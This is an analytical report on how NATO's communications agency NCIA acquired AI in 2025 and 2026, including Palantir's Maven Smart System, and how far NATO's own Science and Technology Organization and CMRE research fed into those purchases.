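The best-documented link between the two organizations involves sharing research data. CMRE's Data Catalogue lets outside users find and request the centre's datasets. In 2025 CMRE put the catalogue into operation on the NATO Software Factory and a public cloud, according to the centre's *Maritime Resource Enablers*. The Software Factory is a cloud environment for developing and testing software. NCIA's technology office built it in-house, according to the agency's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026).

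SHAPE then paid CMRE for a pilot catalogue of its own, so that staff across Allied Command Operations could find one another's data. CMRE adapted its existing software to NATO's data architecture and delivered the catalogue on the same NCIA platform. In this case a research product reached a military headquarters through NCIA's infrastructure, but SHAPE was the customer, and there is no sign that NCIA chose the catalogue or took over its upkeep.

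CMRE and Allied Command Transformation also built a "data mesh", in which data owners publish descriptions of their data and other users request access. More than 150 people used it at the September exercises to get controlled access to hundreds of data products. It was a pilot, and CMRE doesn't name a permanent operator in its account.

Using the Software Factory probably requires a written arrangement, because NCIA's *DevSecOps Service* describes the underlying platform as a service for customers. CMRE could also be one of the smaller bodies with which NCIA had 142 support agreements in 2025, but the agency does not list them. Either arrangement would cover computing services and need not commit anyone to adopt research.

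A search found no research agreement between NCIA and CMRE. The closest match is a partnership statement that NCIA and MARCOM signed in 2016. NCIA's *MARCOM and NCI Agency sign Joint Partnership Statement* (2016) places the statement within a wider maritime partnership that includes CMRE and Allied Command Transformation, but neither of those two signed it. CMRE does publicize such agreements with other bodies. It has had a memorandum of understanding with Canada's defence research agency since 2016 and has announced the renewal of another with an Italian naval test centre in La Spezia.

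## How NCIA obtained AI in 2025 and 2026, and what part STO research played

NCIA's largest AI system, Maven Smart System NATO, came from the American software company Palantir. In 2025 the agency also added AI functions to existing NATO planning and missile defence tools, and its own staff seem to have done most of that work. No public document links any of this AI to an STO panel or to CMRE, though research could have influenced it through requirements, standards or tests.

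### Maven Smart System NATO

Maven collects data from separate command and intelligence systems so that staff can search, map and analyse it in one place. This depends on an ontology, a shared scheme that defines what each kind of data describes. Colonel Arnel David, who directs Task Force Maven at SHAPE, explains in NCIA's magazine NITECH that the ontology might class a jet as an air platform with certain weapon systems. An AI model trained on one system's terms can then use data from another. Maven also records where each piece of data came from and how it has changed, so an analyst can check the data behind a recommendation.

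The American armed forces already knew Maven well when NATO bought it. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five US combatant commands. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls NATO's purchase one of the fastest in its history, with six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system. The announcement does not mention a competition.

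| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About September 2024 | NATO outlines the requirement (inferred from the six months) |
| 25 March 2025 | NCIA and Palantir finalize the acquisition |
| July 2025 | The system passes acceptance tests with SHAPE's operators |
| December 2025 | NATO declares interim operational capability |
| 22 June 2026 | The system reaches full technical operational capability |

NCIA says in its annual report that it took 18 months to go from funding approval to operational status, but doesn't specify whether "operational" means interim or full capability. If it means interim capability, funding was approved in about June 2024, before NATO had outlined the requirement. An approval date of December 2024, counted back from full capability, fits the other dates better.

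Full capability was due in May 2026 but came slightly late. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), NCIA's acting chief operating officer told SHAPE in a letter of 26 June that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for use on the classified network. "Technical" probably means that the software was ready, since the command still had to introduce it across its subordinate headquarters. NCIA had planned for just over 1,000 users, but SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* later put the number above 10,000.

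The STO does not appear in any of these accounts. David names two main partners, NCIA and the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which supports start-ups working on defence technology. The task force also shares code with the American commands that use Maven.

STO research could still enter Maven. The system runs AI models from different developers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, and David describes a "builder's corner" where new applications appear almost daily. SHAPE also wants to use Maven to adopt modelling and simulation developed elsewhere in the alliance. MSG-195's on-demand simulations would be an obvious candidate, because NATO could connect them to a platform it already owns. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this.

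NCIA has since bought other commercial systems. In November 2025 it chose Google to provide classified cloud services, including AI, for the NATO-Ukraine analysis and training centre in Poland, as Breaking Defense reported. On 7 July 2026 it signed contracts with Palantir, Anduril and Athea to modernize air command and control, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*.

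NCIA's *eAirC2 Data Platform, Governance, and Usage* (2026) gave notice on 12 February of a purchase for one part of the air command programme, with bidding planned from 16 March to 8 May and an award in late July. An STO panel can't complete a feasibility study in that time, so any STO research that affected the purchase would have had to reach the people who wrote the requirement well before February.

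### AI in planning and missile defence tools

The planning assistant is one of the first AI functions that NCIA has built into a "functional area service", NATO's term for software that supports a particular kind of staff work. The annual report doesn't name the service. Judging by the assistant's purpose, it is probably TOPFAS, NATO's software for planning operations.

TOPFAS came from the acquisition side of NATO. *Tools for Operations Planning Functional Area Services* (2010), by NCIA's predecessor NC3A, describes how the agency began a new version in 2005, using what it had learned from versions in the field since 2001. NC3A tried the software in multinational experiments and with NATO's force in Afghanistan, then used the lessons to improve it. NCIA therefore inherited a way of developing software that did not depend on the research panels.

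The AI functions probably came about in a similar way. Luz Fernandez, NCIA's chief of digital innovation and technology, lists work "from missile analysis to operational planning" among her organization's AI solutions. According to NCIA (2025), its team of 20 data scientists and engineers had delivered 15 AI projects to 11 NATO entities since 2018. The team could have used published STO research in any of these projects, but NCIA does not list its sources.

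The team can also train and test models in SANDI, a classified computing environment. NCIA's *Data Science and AI Sandbox* describes it as the first computing hardware of its kind available to NATO. Data scientists from across the alliance have used it in a hackathon to explore a large classified dataset. Some of them may have belonged to STO research groups.

NCIA has published no list of functions and no test results for either the planning assistant or the missile defence AI. If the planning assistant helps planners follow a commander's information needs, it overlaps with ANTICIPE, the STO prototype from the 2023 exercise. All the annual report says about the missile defence AI is that NCIA added it to several tools.

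A contractor may have supplied part of the missile defence work. NCIA's *Invitation For Bid IFB-CO-115498-TOPFAS-BMD Amendment 5* (2023) concerns a competition, opened in December 2022, for a missile defence version of TOPFAS. In 2025 NCIA also connected its missile defence applications to American and Italian systems at its test bed in The Hague, and Allied Command Transformation led the review of the results. This tested whether the systems worked together from end to end, but did not necessarily test the AI.

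Allied Command Transformation also develops its own AI tools. It presents AI FELIX, a digital assistant that reduces repetitive staff work, as one of its main prototypes. A command that needs an AI assistant can therefore get a prototype from Allied Command Transformation, software from NCIA's data scientists or a product from a company without going to the STO.

### The Technology Strategy, the Centre of Excellence and the Digital Foundry

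NCIA has its own ways of finding new technology. Its first Technology Strategy, presented in December 2024, has six themes: data exploitation, cloud computing, space, next-generation networks, cyber security and quantum technology. NCIA (2024) describes a three-day consultation in The Hague that October, with industry attending the first two days and NATO "stakeholders" joining on the third. NCIA does not say whether the STO was one of them.

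The STO could have contributed much, particularly on quantum technology. In 2024 it counted 31 quantum-related activities among its panels' studies, and CMRE was developing a quantum laboratory. If NCIA's strategists did not consult these researchers, they missed the largest body of quantum work within NATO.

The Data and AI Centre of Excellence is to be the hub for data-driven innovation across NATO. NCIA's annual report dates it to 2025, whereas Fernandez wrote that the existing data science and AI team would become the centre "as of 2026". The earlier date is probably that of the decision and the later one that of the formal start. Fernandez's account also suggests that NCIA gave an existing team a wider role rather than creating a new research institute.

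NCIA opened the Digital Foundry in The Hague on 10 December 2025 as a platform on which NATO bodies, countries, companies and non-profit organizations can develop and test technology. NCIA (2025) says work has begun on joining its own laboratories and test environments into one architecture. NCIA wants the wider network to be able, by 2030, to turn new technologies into operational tools within six months.

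The Foundry is NCIA's most direct attempt to close the gap between research and acquisition, known as the valley of death. Researchers with a prototype often have no access to the systems it must work with, and the Foundry should provide that access. Antonio Calderon, then NCIA's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense (2024) that innovators could connect to the agency's air command, missile defence and cryptography laboratories. He expected products and prototypes from industry, academia, "national centers" and DIANA's start-ups.

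A search found no role for the STO or CMRE in the strategy, the centre or the Foundry. The Foundry's launch announcement lists the strategic commands, DIANA and allied countries as participants. Many of the national centres that Calderon had in mind probably also supply experts to STO panels, so panel research could be contributed under a country's name. CMRE has a more practical route into the Foundry because its data catalogue already runs on the NATO Software Factory, one of the environments that Fernandez wants the Foundry to connect.

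NCIA's *NATO Summit* (2025) announced a partnership with the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which companies advise the alliance. The partnership is meant to support NATO's technological priorities. A search found no equivalent agreement between NCIA and the STO.

Research groups with access to the Foundry would still need funding. The public descriptions don't cover who pays when a group wants to use a laboratory or needs an engineer's help. If the group must first find a sponsor, the Foundry will mainly help projects that already have one.

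### The Principles of Responsible Use and the Chief Scientist's paper

The most specific claim that STO work influenced NATO's AI concerns a policy, the revised AI strategy. In March 2024 the Chief Scientist, Bryan Wells, gave NATO's Innovation Board a "food for thought" paper on human-centred design. It dealt with ways to make AI "responsible-by-design", which means considering during design how people will understand and control a system. The STO says the paper contributed to the evidence base for the strategy.

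NATO published that strategy on 10 July 2024. Its priorities included further work to put the Principles of Responsible Use into practice (NATO, 2024). NCIA reported that it had "advanced compliance" with the principles in 2025.

The Principles come from the first AI strategy, of 2021. Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces them. In outline, they require the following:

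- Lawfulness: developers and users of AI follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: the people concerned can understand an application well enough, and reviewers can examine its methods and sources.
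- Reliability: each application has a defined use, and tests cover its safety, security and robustness in that use throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended behaviour and, if necessary, switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

The Chief Scientist's paper cannot have shaped the Principles, because it came out more than two years after them. NATO attributes the Principles to existing allied approaches and to work in international forums. Earlier STO research may have been part of that background, but NATO does not mention it.

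The paper may well have influenced the 2024 strategy's emphasis on implementation. It went to a relevant board four months before the strategy was published, though much of the drafting may already have been done by then. The claim that it "contributed to the evidence base" comes from the STO itself and could mean anything from a major change to a footnote. Comparing drafts from before and after March 2024 would settle the matter, but none are public.

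The link to NCIA is weaker still. The agency had to follow the Principles with or without the Chief Scientist's paper, because NATO applies them to AI that it develops or considers deploying. The annual report does not describe what NCIA did to comply. Only a design rule or test that came from the paper would show that it affected an NCIA system.

Palantir has specialized in managing data for two decades and needed no prompting from the STO to make Maven record where its data came from. That record supports traceability, and David presents it as a way for commanders to explain their decisions, so it could easily be mistaken for a result of STO research.

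### Whether commercial buying bypasses NATO research

The purchase of Maven is good evidence that NATO can acquire AI without its own researchers. It took six months to go from requirement to contract, while an STO panel study takes about four years. NATO must have chosen Maven mainly because American commands were already using it, and no STO study could have matched that experience.

NATO bypassed its own research only if that research offered an alternative to Maven, which is doubtful. The panels had produced useful parts, such as methods for sharing sensors and sending messages between networks, but no system to combine an entire headquarters' data. The NATO Association of Canada's *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems* identifies a similar weakness in the STO's highlights for 2025, arguing that data infrastructure, AI-driven autonomy and multi-domain operations are advancing quickly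 but not coherently. Maven's main attraction was that it joined such pieces together.

Research could also have affected the requirement. ANTICIPE appeared in a NATO exercise about a year before Allied Command Operations' need for Maven took shape, and it may have made officers more willing to use AI in a headquarters. No document records this effect, and the American example is enough to explain the requirement.

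The argument that research still matters is stronger for standards. Task Force Maven told SIGNAL Media that it was still pursuing NATO standardization agreements (STANAGs), although its development cycles take days or weeks instead of years. Maven's standard will probably follow a product that thousands of people already use, whereas in underwater communications an STO group defined protocols before countries adopted them.

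That makes independent work on standards more important, because members do not all want the same product. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. France has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, according to SIGNAL Media. These systems will have to exchange data. An STO panel could test a common format with several countries' software without favouring one supplier, though there is no public record of such a study for Maven.

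STO research could also help NCIA test AI. The STO's main study of attacks on machine learning will finish too late for Maven's acceptance tests, but NCIA could use the results to test the new models and applications that will continue to be added to the platform.

NATO's procurement changes could help research indirectly. A revised policy for all common-funded purchases took effect in July 2025. It can't be the reason NATO bought Maven so quickly, because that deal was already complete. NCIA's supervisory board has since approved a new acquisition directive, and the agency is finishing the detailed rules. NCIA doesn't mention a route for prototypes from NATO's own laboratories in its account of the policy.

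NCIA is also using "outcome-based requirements", which state what a system must achieve and leave the design to the bidder. It combines them with fixed deadlines for evaluating bids, and says that this has cut evaluations from months to weeks. Under such a contract, STO research is less likely to determine the design, but it could still help NCIA decide which outcomes are realistic and how to measure them. Bidders could also use the research in their offers.

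NCIA's contact with companies is currently much easier to document than its contact with researchers. In 2025 it held workshops for 322 companies before competitions began and awarded contracts worth €1.27 billion, 37% more than in 2024. The annual report has no comparable figure for contact with researchers.

NCIA and STO staff can meet at the TIDE Sprint, an interoperability meeting that Allied Command Transformation hosts. Scientists, engineers, military operators and companies attended the event in Istanbul from 4 to 8 May 2026, but NCIA (2026) does not say whether any of the scientists came from the STO. NCIA reports that its staff presented the Software Factory, a data-sharing project and a new framework for judging interoperability from exercise results. The framework is a natural subject for cooperation, because both CMRE and the panels test their work in exercises.

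NCIA's reorganization may change who in the agency deals with researchers. NCIA (2026) announced on 1 July that it would reorganize around customers, product strategy, data and digital infrastructure, with the new structure in full effect in 2027. It also promised to connect capability planning more closely with delivery and support. That could give researchers an earlier chance to influence a purchase if someone in the new structure has the job of following their work, but NCIA did not assign that job to anyone in the announcement.
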